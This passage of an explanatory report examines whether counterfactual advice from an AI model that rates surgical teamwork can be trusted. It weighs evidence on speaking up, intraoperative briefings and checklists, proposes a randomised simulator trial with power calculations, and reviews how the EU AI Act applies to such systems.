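When a real person changes, the other two react. The difference that matters to the team is therefore

Y(x₁′, x₂′, x₃′) − Y(x₁, x₂, x₃),

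where x₂′ and x₃′ are whatever the others do in response. The recording can't show those reactions, because they never happened.

De Luca and colleagues borrow a behaviour from a better-rated team, but that doesn't solve this problem, because different people were reacting to it there. A leader who copies that team's leader by asking for confirmation may get a prompt answer from one nurse and irritated silence from another.

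### Removing an objection

Suppose that a patient's blood pressure is falling and that, separately, a swab is missing. The anaesthetist sharply interrupts the surgeon about the blood pressure, and the surgeon stops to deal with it. The nurse had been unsure whether this surgeon would put up with interruptions. Seeing that the surgeon listened, she mentions the swab. Let a be 1 if the anaesthetist speaks and n be 1 if the nurse does, and suppose the surgeon acts on every warning. The number of problems the team catches is

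Y(a, n) = a + n = 1 + 1 = 2.

A model that associates sharp voices with poor cooperation might suggest removing the anaesthetist's remark. The edited record would still contain the nurse's warning, so the team would appear to have caught one problem. In a real team, the nurse would have stayed silent too, and the team would have missed both problems.

The sharp tone could instead have frightened the nurse into silence, so that the team caught only the falling blood pressure. Without the interruption, she might have mentioned the swab, but the team would have missed the blood pressure and still caught only one of the two problems. The best change in that case would be for the anaesthetist to give the same warning more politely, so that the nurse spoke too. A trainer has to know how this nurse reacts to this anaesthetist to choose between these pieces of advice.

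### Who finds it hard to speak up?

A request to talk less affects team members differently depending on their rank. *Leveraging the perfusionist-surgeon dyad to improve the culture of safety* describes a traditionally extreme hierarchy in heart surgery, in which surgeons are freer to speak than the people below them. People lower down often have less psychological safety, which is the sense that they can ask a question or point out a mistake without suffering for it. A surgeon who agrees to talk less will still give instructions, but a junior nurse may take the same request as a reason to keep a doubt to herself.

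Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, asked 1,013 nurses and doctors in cancer care what they would do in invented cases. Most said they would speak up. If a supervisor failed to check a prescription, 74 to 96 per cent said they would do so, depending on the details. But staff without a managerial role found the decision harder and more uncomfortable. Murphy, in *To err is human. To speak up?*, describes a study in which trainee doctors were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior doctor than by a nurse or another trainee.

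People seem to speak up less in practice than they expect to. AHRQ PSNet's *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (2013) summarises a simulation by Sydor and colleagues in which a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had refused one on religious grounds. Most of the anaesthesia trainees obeyed. When the researchers had set up the team without a hierarchy, most did not even question the order. In another simulation, reported in *Get Over It*, 28 trainee surgeons mostly responded passively to staged harassment.

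It therefore matters whom the advice names. The annotators of the surgical clips mostly blamed one person at a time, and De Luca and colleagues report that two team members, identified only by number, got most of the blame. That may be fair, but an unanswered question involves two people. The nurse may have asked too quietly, or the surgeon may have been using a saw.

Widmer and colleagues cite earlier research in which surgeons started most off-topic talk and nearly always addressed other surgeons. Advice to "the team" to chat less would then apply mainly to its most senior members, although a student or nurse might be the one to feel rebuked.

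### Does a leader's manner matter?

One suggestion from the surgical models was that a leader should adopt a calmer tone. The best evidence for a similar change comes from *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), a randomised trial with 55 medical students. Each student assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon had been told either to encourage or to discourage the student, and then made a mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82 per cent spoke up, compared with 30 per cent of the discouraged students.

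A trial with anaesthesia trainees had less clear results. AHRQ PSNet's *Power and conflict* (2015) describes how Friedman and colleagues had a senior anaesthetist follow a script, acting either strict or inclusive while making wrong decisions in a simulated emergency. The 34 trainees had four chances to object. The median score for their best challenge was 3.5 with the inclusive anaesthetist and 3.0 with the strict one, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group challenged the decisions effectively.

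A leader's manner can therefore make a large difference, at least to students in a simulator, but a pleasant manner isn't always enough. A calm voice also isn't the same as encouragement, because a surgeon could move into the "Calm Leader" class without asking what anybody else thought. The surgeon's voice may also depend more on the operation than on the surgeon, since *Noise in the operating room coincides with surgical difficulty* links louder rooms to harder cases.

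The case for telling leaders not to be rude is stronger. In interviews for *The anatomy of safe surgical teams*, Norwegian operating room staff from every specialty said they had experienced condescending remarks, and that such remarks made their own work worse. These are personal accounts, not measurements, but a leader who answers a nurse politely loses little even if the benefit is small.

### When "chat less" may be good advice

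Off-topic talk may do harm at certain moments. For *Impact of case-relevant and case-irrelevant communication within the surgical team* (Tschan, Seelandt and colleagues, 2015), psychologists observed 167 open abdominal operations at a Swiss university hospital and recorded every exchange at the table. Ten patients later developed an infection of the incision. In the last 20 minutes, when the surgeons were closing the wound, these patients' teams averaged 6.9 exchanges unrelated to the operation, compared with 2.9 for teams whose patients had no infection. After adjustment for other risks, each additional off-topic exchange was associated with 29 per cent higher odds of infection (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 55 per cent).

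Tschan and colleagues suggest that talking distracts surgeons while they are stitching. Off-topic talk earlier in the operation had no clear link with infection once they took the closing phase into account. If talking during closing does cause infections, the right advice is to avoid off-topic talk until the last stitch is done, which is much narrower than "chat less".

But there were only ten infections, and other things change as an operation ends. At what appears to be the same hospital, Widmer and colleagues found that the senior surgeon usually left before the closing phase. Small talk then rose from about 1.0 conversations an hour to 1.9. They say tiredness after a long operation may also have contributed. A tired or less experienced surgeon might both chat more and stitch less well, and then silence would not prevent the infections.

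Off-topic talk is also a small part of what teams say, about 13 per cent of the communication that Widmer and colleagues observed at the table. In Medical Xpress' *Good communication in the operating room prevents patient complications* (2015), Guido Beldi, the senior surgeon on the infection study, says that such talk is important for a good team climate but that too much of it can distract. A model that includes only the links between speakers doesn't show whether off-topic talk is helping a team or distracting it.

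### A briefing that adds talk

The infection study also found that patients had fewer deep infections when teams talked more about the operation itself. Unlike the surgical models' developers so far, the researchers then asked teams to change how they talked. They designed a briefing called StOP?, in which the surgeon pauses, tells everyone the status of the operation, the next objectives and any likely problems, and then asks for questions. It usually takes 30 to 90 seconds.

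Tschan, Keller and colleagues, in *Effects of structured intraoperative briefings on patient outcomes*, compared nine months before the briefings with nine months after their introduction in four Swiss hospital departments. The study included 8,256 patients. These are the results after adjustment for differences between the patients:

| Outcome | Before | With briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Infection at the site of surgery | 9.8% | 9.6% |
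| Death within 30 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Unplanned further operation | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Unusually long hospital stay | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Infection was the main outcome, partly because of the earlier study, and it hardly changed. The other three outcomes improved by more than chance would explain. Tschan and colleagues suggest that infections may depend on talk among the people at the table, whereas the briefing mainly changes communication with those further away. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. A sensible-looking correlation with a plausible mechanism did not predict what happened when teams changed their behaviour.

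The fall in deaths is encouraging but uncertain. There were 60 deaths before and 42 afterwards, and without the adjustment the difference was on the border of what chance could explain. The study had no hospitals that carried on as usual over the same period, so we can't rule out that surgery was improving anyway. Tschan and colleagues know of no general changes in Swiss surgery or reorganisations at these hospitals that would explain the results.

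Nurses confirmed a briefing in only 61 per cent of operations during the second period. Deaths were even rarer in those operations, at 0.7 per cent, but 77 per cent of those operations were planned, compared with 67 per cent of all operations in that period. Surgeons may have skipped the briefing more often in emergencies, where patients are more likely to die. The comparison of all patients before and after is therefore more trustworthy.

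The briefings did not measurably change the length of operations, which averaged 2.24 hours before briefings were introduced and 2.26 hours with them. A model trained to predict operating time would have given no reason to recommend briefings, even if they saved lives.

A smaller study, *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues, 2026), used questionnaires collected after 371 operations in three of the hospitals to measure how the briefings affected the team. With the briefings, anaesthesia staff's rating of how well informed they felt rose from 4.8 to 5.6 out of 7. The rating from circulating nurses, who fetch equipment and work away from the table, rose from 5.2 to 5.8. Both groups also found it somewhat easier to speak up, as did the nurses who hand over the instruments.

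Trainee surgeons didn't change, perhaps because they stand at the table and already rated their ease of speaking up at about 6.1. That figure may be optimistic, given how trainees behave in simulations. All of these ratings are self-reported, and the staff knew which period they were in.

Tschan and colleagues mention earlier research in which surgeons directed less than 1 per cent of their communication to the whole team. In the surgical graphs, a surgeon's remark to an assistant looks much like a briefing to the whole team, so a search could not recommend replacing one with the other.

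A randomised trial of the briefings, described in *StOP?*, assigns 400 surgeons to either training or their usual practice and is expected to cover 14,000 operations. The trial register gave April 2026 as the completion date, but no results seem to be out yet. Interference could affect this trial too, because a nurse who gets used to asking questions with a trained surgeon may also start asking them with an untrained one. The trial would then underestimate the benefit of training.

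### Checklists and team training

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist asks the team to pause before and after an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure. Haynes and colleagues (2009), cited by Tschan and colleagues, introduced it in eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent.

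Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a much smaller benefit in 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada. Across more than 200,000 operations, the death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent after the hospitals adopted checklists, a difference that could be due to chance. The smaller benefit may partly reflect which hospitals took part. Tschan and colleagues note that the most consistent benefits have come from hospitals that volunteered, where staff may have been keener to use the checklist properly. Staff who are ordered to use a checklist may tick the boxes without changing how they talk to each other.

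There is less evidence for team training in surgery. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a programme at American veterans' hospitals that taught staff to challenge one another when they saw a risk, and to brief one another before operations and debrief afterwards. Deaths fell by 18 per cent in a year at the 74 hospitals that had taken part and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet taken part. The researchers did not assign hospitals to the training at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

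These programmes ask everyone on a team to change together. A nurse learns to raise concerns in the same course that teaches the surgeon to expect them. Advice given to one person lacks that support, so a nurse who follows it may face a surgeon who hasn't heard of it. The disadvantage of a whole programme is that nobody can tell which part helped.

### Showing a group how much each person talks

Automated feedback on meetings is usually about how much people talk. DiMicco and colleagues (2004) gave groups a shared display of each member's participation during a discussion. The people who talked most tended to talk less, but the quiet ones did not talk much more. Learners in the tutoring trial likewise didn't talk more after seeing their combined share of the talk. Holding back is easier than thinking of something to say, and a person may be quiet because of somebody else in the room.

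Equal shares of the conversation are not always a sensible target. In an operation, the surgeon knows things nobody else does, and the briefings worked partly by getting surgeons to say more. A display that embarrassed a talkative surgeon into silence could leave the anaesthetist less well informed.

A newer study looked at meetings that drift off topic, which is close to the advice about off-topic talk. Chen and colleagues (2025) had 15 office workers try two AI prototypes that used data from their own meetings. One quietly displayed how the discussion related to its goals, and the other interrupted. The quiet version helped people stay focused without intruding. The interrupting version was better at getting them to stop and act, but it risked breaking up the conversation. The researchers collected people's reactions and did not test whether their meetings achieved more.

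### During the operation or afterwards?

The same trade-off is sharper in surgery. *No signs of check-list fatigue* explains that operating takes so much concentration, particularly on the hands, that surgeons may fail to notice what the rest of the team needs to know. Paying attention to the team is already a task, and a message telling the surgeon to sound calmer adds another, possibly during a difficult cut.

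The StOP? briefing avoids this by letting the surgeon choose the moment, usually a natural break between two stages. The method by De Luca and colleagues looks for the earliest point at which it could recommend a change, which may be the worst time to interrupt. However, the system cannot yet give live advice, because people still have to correct its transcripts by hand.

Advice given during an operation could still help that patient. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care* (2025) tested this with a remote team that reviewed cases and sent recommendations to anaesthesia staff during operations. The 35,302 patients randomly assigned to this support did not differ significantly from patients given usual care in deaths or in the three complications the researchers tracked. The recommendations concerned medical care, such as how to respond to abnormal readings, and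 the reasons for such advice are usually much clearer than the reasons for a change of tone.

During an operation, a team only has time to follow a system's advice or ignore it, but afterwards people can question it more easily. If the system suggests that the leader ignored a nurse, the team can replay the video, the leader can explain that she was counting swabs, and the nurse can say whether she minded. They may discover that they were reacting to each other, which advice to only one of them would not have shown.

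Discussing performance afterwards also tends to improve it. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples from studies of debriefing, in medicine and elsewhere, and found an average improvement of about 25 per cent over no debriefing. The studies did not compare debriefing with live advice, and few if any of the debriefings would have used suggestions from a model. Much of the benefit may come from people talking through what happened, whatever prompted the conversation.

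A debriefing doesn't remove differences in rank. In *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, only 36 per cent of anaesthesia trainees agreed that their leaders encouraged them to report incidents they had seen. A trainee whose leaders don't encourage reporting may not dare to tell a surgeon that the system is wrong about who was at fault, and may find it even harder if the surgeon accepts its conclusion.

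## What evidence and safeguards should come before users see the advice?

If a trainee can't easily tell a surgeon that the system is wrong, most of the checking has to happen before anyone sees its advice. Researchers disagree about how much checking is enough, and some would not show this kind of advice at all.

### Four views on what to show

De Luca and colleagues want experts to validate the suggestions and clinicians to receive them as feedback they can act on. They are motivated by patient safety, which poor teamwork threatens. A specific suggestion gives a team something to do, unlike a predicted low rating for communication, and each of theirs describes something a real team did. Such advice is also usually easy to try.

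The two annotators in the August study compared the new method with CoDy, so they showed only that they preferred one method to the other. In a harder test, surgeons would watch a video of a team and then see pairs of suggestions, one that the system made for that team and one that it made for a different team. They would pick the one they thought was made for the team in the video. With 20 pairs, a surgeon who was guessing would get about 10 right, and would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. If surgeons did no better than guessing, the suggestions would be good general advice, not advice specific to the team. A perfect score would show that the suggestions fit what happened, but not that following them helps.

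Günther and colleagues would show explanations only with their limits stated, on the explanation cards described earlier. They want to move responsibility from the user to the provider, because the provider can test the model and the user can't. In one of their examples, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. An explanation tool shows how much a patient's age contributed to the prediction, and the contribution tends to be larger for older patients. When the researchers raised one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell, although a doctor reading the explanation would naturally expect it to rise. Their card shows how much the prediction changes with age among similar patients, so the doctor can see when that expectation is wrong.

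König and colleagues take a stricter view. They caution against both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, and would recommend only actions that change causes of the outcome. They worry mainly that people will waste effort if advice that changes only the model's prediction stops working after the model is refitted.

The strictest critics would keep after-the-fact explanations of opaque models out of high-stakes decisions. Günther and colleagues cite Rudin (2019), who urges developers to use models that people can understand directly, and Ghassemi and colleagues (2021), who object that explanation methods in medicine leave it to people "to decide what a given explanation might mean". Martens and colleagues think explanations can be vital, but they point out that an explanation program adds another complicated layer to a system that was already hard to understand. A convincing explanation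 can also give users the illusion that they understand the model, and so lead them to follow a bad prediction.

### Where they disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the reader wants to do with the explanation. Günther and colleagues assume that their doctor wants to know whether to trust a prediction, not what causes heart disease, and a card can help with that. But a trainer who wants to improve a team needs to know what causes its performance, and even a card that described the model perfectly would not answer that. König and colleagues therefore have the better argument when the advice is about behaviour.

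Their rule is hard to apply, though, because it needs a causal graph that nobody has for surgical teams. A hospital that applied it strictly would show none of the current suggestions. The hospital would lose little by waiting, since its trainers can go on debriefing teams as they do now.

De Luca and colleagues differ from the strictest critics mainly on how well experts catch mistakes. Experts will probably reject absurd advice but may accept a plausible mistake such as "chat less". Expert review is still worth having, but it is weakest for plausible advice, which people are most likely to follow.

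Replacing the opaque model with a readable one wouldn't show whether following the advice helps either. Suppose a model's only rule is that teams with more than ten off-topic exchanges score a point lower. Everyone can see how it works and what would change its prediction, without running a search. But the rule still describes only a correlation, which the same confounders could explain.

A readable model might also predict less well. In the August study by De Luca and colleagues, a random forest that did not use links or timing had an average macro-F1 of 60.2 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent for the graph model. They did not test a model designed to be readable, so any loss in performance from switching to one is unknown.

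### Matching the evidence to the claim

A hospital doesn't have to accept one of these views for everything on the screen. It can require each statement to have the evidence that its wording calls for:

| What the screen says | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Without these exchanges, the model would have predicted a 5 instead of a 3." | A rerun of the model on the edited record |
| "The model gives the same suggestion when we train it again." | Repeated refits |
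| "The chatter may have made the team lose track of the operation." | A causal graph, with arguments for it |
| "Chat less while you are fitting the implant." | A trial in which teams given this advice did better |

The August study's advice to "respond more promptly" is a recommendation, so it needs a trial. The published method doesn't include even the rerun needed to support a statement about the model.

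König and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining a model, even on the same data, invalidated earlier recommendations. Ten refits are a reasonable start but not a very strict test. If a quarter of all possible refits would disagree with a suggestion, ten would still all agree with it about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). To be fairly confident that fewer than one in 20 would disagree, a developer needs 59 agreeing refits, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The developer should also leave out a different operation each time, to see whether the suggestion depends on a single unusual team.

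A causal graph supports a hypothesis only if somebody has argued for the graph. For the chatter, the developer would draw an arrow from off-topic talk to losing track of the operation, then set out the main alternatives and the pattern each would produce in the recordings. If losing track leads to chatter, the chatter should start afterwards. If inexperience causes both, the link between them should be much weaker among teams whose leaders have similar experience. Even if the recordings fit the first arrow best, the advice on the screen should still include "may", because a cause that nobody thought of could produce the same pattern.

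A trial can show whether advice works without the other evidence. If teams reliably do better after hearing a piece of advice, it hardly matters whether the model's prediction would have changed. But a trial takes months, while rerunning the model takes moments, so it makes sense to drop suggestions that fail the quick tests first.

### A trial in the simulator

Nobody seems to have run a trial of the surgical suggestions. In one possible design, each team performs a simulated knee replacement, has a 15-minute debriefing with a trainer, and performs another operation a week later. Every trainer can replay the video. Chance determines what else the trainer brings to the debriefing:

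- the system's suggestion for this team;
- a sham suggestion, which the system made for another team;
- no suggestion, so that the team has an ordinary debriefing.

The sham should concern the same role and sound equally plausible, but the researchers should first check that it would not raise this team's predicted rating. It is there because a team may try harder after getting specific advice from a computer, whatever the advice is. With all three groups, the researchers can distinguish several results:

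| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Teams do best with the system's own suggestion | The system chooses advice that helps |
| Both kinds of suggestion beat the ordinary debriefing equally | Specific advice helps, but the model's choice adds nothing |
| All three groups do about equally well | Any benefit is too small for this trial to detect |
| Teams do best with the ordinary debriefing | The suggestions get in the way of a useful conversation |

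Before any debriefing, two clinicians read all the suggestions without knowing which are shams. They remove any that could discourage someone from raising a concern or lead the team to skip a check. The trial tests the system together with this screening, so a hospital that adopted the system would have to keep the screening. Participants agree in advance that they may receive a sham, and the researchers tell them afterwards if they did.

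The researchers randomise whole teams, because a surgeon who changes their behaviour will affect the nurse. Nobody may belong to two teams, because advice could then spread from one group to another. A computer assigns each team to a group only after the team's first operation. It assigns teams with experienced leaders separately from teams with trainee leaders, to keep the groups similar. The analysis keeps every team in its assigned group, even if it ignored the advice, because teams that follow advice may be better to begin with.

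Trainers and teams know whether they received a suggestion, but not whether it is real. Two raters score videos of both operations in random order, without knowing the team's group or which operation came first. A rater may still suspect that a leader who suddenly asks for confirmation before every step was advised to do so. The researchers should therefore ask the raters to guess each team's group at the end and report how often they were right.

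The main outcome measure is the observers' rating of teamwork in the second operation. But the model was trained to predict such ratings, so teams that follow its suggestions could get higher ratings without working together any better. The researchers therefore also plant a hazard in each operation, such as a missing swab that only a junior nurse can notice. They record whether anyone mentions it, how long that takes and whether the team skips any safety checks. They also ask each person in private whether they felt able to speak up, and bring the teams back after three months to see whether any change has lasted.

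An independent committee reviews the safety results when 32 teams in each group have finished. It stops the use of the system's suggestions if teams receiving them have missed the hazard more often than teams with ordinary debriefings, by a margin that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. If 8 of the 32 ordinary teams missed it, 16 misses among the 32 teams receiving the system's suggestions would be enough to stop their use. The same rule applies to the sham suggestions. The trial also pauses at once if someone reports holding back a warning because of a suggestion. The committee doesn't stop the trial early for good results, because early gains often shrink and the remaining teams help detect harm.

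### How many teams would it take?

The number depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Half a standard deviation is a reasonable target. If teams' ratings typically differ from the average by about one point on a seven-point scale, this target is half a point. With a difference of half a standard deviation, a team picked at random from the better group would outscore one from the other about 64 per cent of the time.

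For a comparison of two groups, the usual approximation for the number of teams in each is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d².

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that isn't there to 5 per cent, and z₂ = 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of size d. With d = 0.5,

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63.

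The researchers must estimate the spread of ratings from the data, so a small correction brings this to 64 teams per group. Three groups need 192 teams, 384 operations and, with five people per team, 960 participants.

De Luca and colleagues used 14 procedures in May and 15 in August. They were training a model, not testing advice, so the small numbers aren't a mistake in themselves, but they give an idea of how far the present data are from supporting a recommendation. A comparison between two groups of seven teams would have 80 per cent power only for an effect of about 1.6 standard deviations. Few changes in how people talk are likely to help that much. Cutting each recording into hundreds of 15-second windows doesn't solve this, because the windows still come from the same few teams.

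Adjusting for each team's rating in the first operation could reduce the number of teams needed. If a team's two ratings have a correlation of 0.6, this adjustment cuts the requirement to about 41 teams per group. If the researchers consider the comparisons with the sham and with the ordinary debriefing equally important, they could split the 5 per cent risk between the two comparisons. That would raise the requirement to about 78 teams per group without the baseline adjustment.

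Even with 64 teams per group, the trial would reliably detect only large safety problems. If 25 per cent of teams normally miss the hazard, the trial would have roughly an 85 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent, but only about a 25 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 35 per cent. Finding no significant harm would therefore be only weak evidence that the advice is safe.

The trial would also provide little evidence about any particular suggestion. If the 64 teams were split equally among four kinds of advice, only 16 would receive each kind. Several simulation centres could instead test one suggestion against an ordinary debriefing, which would require 128 teams. The result would apply only to that suggestion, but a trainer could use it to decide whether to give that advice.

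### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Annex III* lists many of these by use. In education, they include systems that evaluate what students have learned, including when the results are used to guide further learning. At work, they include systems that monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour, or help decide on promotion and dismissal.

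A system that rates a hospital's surgical staff and suggests who should change would probably be on that list, and one that assesses students and tells them what to practise might be too. The European Commission explains in *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* that the classification depends partly on the purpose the provider specifies. A tool for studying old recordings and a tool for appraising staff could therefore fall under different rules, even if they used the same model.

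Most of the duties don't apply yet. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU law already regulates. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect state schools and public hospitals.

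Once the duties apply, providers will have to supply instructions that let a hospital or school interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. According to *Article 13* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which its use could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If a provider could foresee that advice to "talk less" might stop a nurse from giving a warning, it should arguably mention that risk. Günther and colleagues think explanation cards could help providers meet these requirements. Employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

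*Article 86*, also in the Commission's edition, gives people a right to an explanation when somebody uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A nurse could probably use this right if a hospital refused to promote her because of the system's ratings, but probably not if the system only made a suggestion in a debriefing. Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

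Data protection law has a separate rule for decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU's Court of Justice applied it in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, after a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. Günther and colleagues cite the case as showing that the person affected must get some explanation. The Court held that a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result could be. Such a statement is very close to a counterfactual explanation. It suits this case because the customer wanted to understand a decision the model had made, but the ruling doesn't imply that the same statement would be good advice.

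### Reading emotions from voices

A different rule could already affect advice about tone. In the wording reproduced by Taylor Wessing (2023), the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless they are intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since that August. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

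The surgical system sorts voices into classes such as "Agitated / Over-aroused" and "Dominant-Aggressive". The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines count anger, fear and sadness among the emotions covered. "Agitated" seems close to these, while "dominant" might describe a manner rather than an emotion. A hospital could argue that it wants calmer teams to protect patients. That argument would be harder to make for a system meant to shorten operations, and harder still for one that judges whether a teacher sounds enthusiastic. Even where the law permits emotion recognition, Annex III treats it as high-risk.

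De Luca and colleagues' model works with the measurements, and they use the voice classes only to make the results easier to interpret. A provider could therefore drop the classes and report that a voice was loud. This would be more accurate, but it might not avoid the ban if the system were still used to infer how people felt.

### What the law leaves out

Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires a provider to prove that following the system's output helps anyone, and neither mentions causal graphs or trials of advice. The accuracy reported in the instructions is the system's, which for a predictive model would normally mean how often its predictions are right. Other laws may require more, for example if a system counts as a medical device.

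Technical standards could fill some of the gap. European standards bodies are still writing the standards for high-risk systems, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The standards could require providers to rerun the model on every suggested change and to say whether anyone has tested the advice on people. Without a requirement like this, a provider could meet its duties under Article 13 by reporting a macro-F1 of 74 per cent and the known risks, and then sell advice that no team has tried.
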